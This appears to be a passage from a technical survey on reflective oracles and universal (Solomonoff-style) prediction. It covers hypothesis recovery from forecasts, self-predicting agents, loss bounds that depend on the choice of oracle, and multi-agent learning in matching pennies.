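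### Reading the hypotheses off the forecasts

These proofs use hypotheses that a machine can compute from the predictor's forecasts. Kusum also asks the reverse question, whether the forecasts contain enough information to compute every hypothesis in the class. Dominance alone doesn't guarantee this, because two measures can stay within a factor of 2 of each other on every string even when one encodes a sequence that no machine can compute from the other.

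Kusum constructs a predictor whose forecasts contain all the hypotheses. The construction changes the forecast after each of the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on to store one conditional probability of one hypothesis. A stored value $p$ becomes the forecast $1/3+p/3$, so a machine can recover $p$ by multiplying the forecast by 3 and subtracting 1. Any infinite sequence begins with at most one of these strings, the one that ends with the sequence's first 0. The change therefore reduces the probability of a string by at most a factor of 3, and the predictor still dominates the whole class.

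The paper leaves open whether the original predictor already has this property, and whether any dominant predictor in the class lacks it. It also leaves open whether the normalised version of Solomonoff's ordinary prior learns random rules about selected bits, a question Lattimore and his coauthors asked in their 2011 paper. Kusum's proof answers that question only for the reflective predictor, because it relies on the clipped forecasts being among the hypotheses.

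### Predictors that include themselves

Meulemans and colleagues use completed programs to model an agent that predicts its own actions and observations. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a program that generates both. Because the agent is part of the universe, a suitable hypothesis class has to include universes containing agents that reason about that same class.

The construction fixes one reflective oracle, completes every program with it, and builds a mixture by the method of Theorem 20. If a completed program generates the universe $\lambda$, the mixture's total excess loss is at most $\log_2(1/w(\lambda))$ bits, where $w(\lambda)$ is the combined weight of all programs whose completion is $\lambda$. A looping program that the oracle completes to $\lambda$ adds to this weight and so tightens the bound.

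Meulemans and colleagues still regard completion as a conceptual drawback, because looping programs influence the forecasts in a way unrelated to the complexity of what the oracle makes them print. They therefore propose a second kind of oracle, which answers questions only about the mixture's predictions. The mixture used with this oracle counts what programs actually print and leaves out the missing mass, as Solomonoff's does.

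The alternative limits oracle calls. Before its first call for each output bit, a machine must compute the maximum number of calls it may make for that bit. This excludes the retry machine, which may call the oracle any number of times. For a fixed sequence of coin flips, a limited machine can reach only finitely many oracle questions before it prints the bit. Its chance of printing the bit therefore changes continuously with the oracle's answer probabilities, even if it loops on some answers.

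The limit also prevents agents from planning optimally over an infinite future, so they can look ahead only a fixed number of steps. All agents that use the oracle must share one prior, whereas a reflective oracle supports agents with different priors. Meulemans and colleagues also don't know whether leaving out the missing mass makes the forecasts unique, since a given prior might allow several such oracles with different mixtures.

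### How much the choice of oracle matters

If a machine $T$ generates the data without consulting an oracle and always returns a bit, its probabilities are the same under every reflective oracle. If $T$ has weight $2^{-\ell}$, the predictor's expected excess loss is at most $\ell$ bits, however the reflective oracle treats looping programs. A result of Wyeth and colleagues implies a bound of this kind for every estimable measure, with a constant that doesn't depend on the oracle.

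This also limits how far two predictors with different oracles can disagree. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared errors of each predictor's forecasts add up to at most $(\ell\ln 2)/2$ on average. The squared gap between two forecasts is at most twice the sum of their squared errors, so the squared gaps add up to at most $2\ell\ln 2$ on average. For $\ell=100$, the forecasts differ by more than 0.1 at no more than about 13,900 positions on average, however long the sequence is.

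The bound limits the total loss but not when it occurs. Suppose that the true program has weight $2^{-100}$ and a looping program has weight $2^{-10}$. The oracle may complete the looping program so that it agrees with the true one for a million bits and then differs. If we count only these two hypotheses, the predictor loses about 10 bits over the first million positions. It then gives the correct next bit a probability of about $2^{-90}$ and loses another 90 bits on that prediction. The total is 100 bits, as dominance allows, but anyone who relied on that forecast would have been badly misled.

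For sequences that no ordinary program generates, the choice of reflective oracle can permanently affect how well the predictor does. Given any reflective oracle $O'$, let $z$ be the sequence whose next bit is always the one to which the predictor with $O'$ gives less probability, or 0 in a tie. With $O'$, the predictor then never gives the correct bit a probability above 1/2. Suppose a machine of weight $2^{-20}$ loops on every input. Some other reflective oracle $O$ completes this machine so that it generates $z$ with certainty. With $O$, the predictor therefore gives the correct bit of $z$ a probability below 1/2 at most 20 times.

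Some of the oracle's influence on the mixture is useful. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A rational player randomises only if both choices have exactly the same value. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that small random changes to the payoffs almost always destroy this equality, so rational players fail to learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes. They add that the oracle can adjust the mixture through its completions until the two values are exactly equal.

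This requires both players to consult the same oracle. A predictor with oracle $O$ has no general guarantee against an opponent that uses $O'$, because the opponent's behaviour may not be among the predictor's hypotheses. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify a shared oracle for separate players, but think it more reasonable when an agent predicts itself. All estimable measures belong to the class under every reflective oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether any others do.
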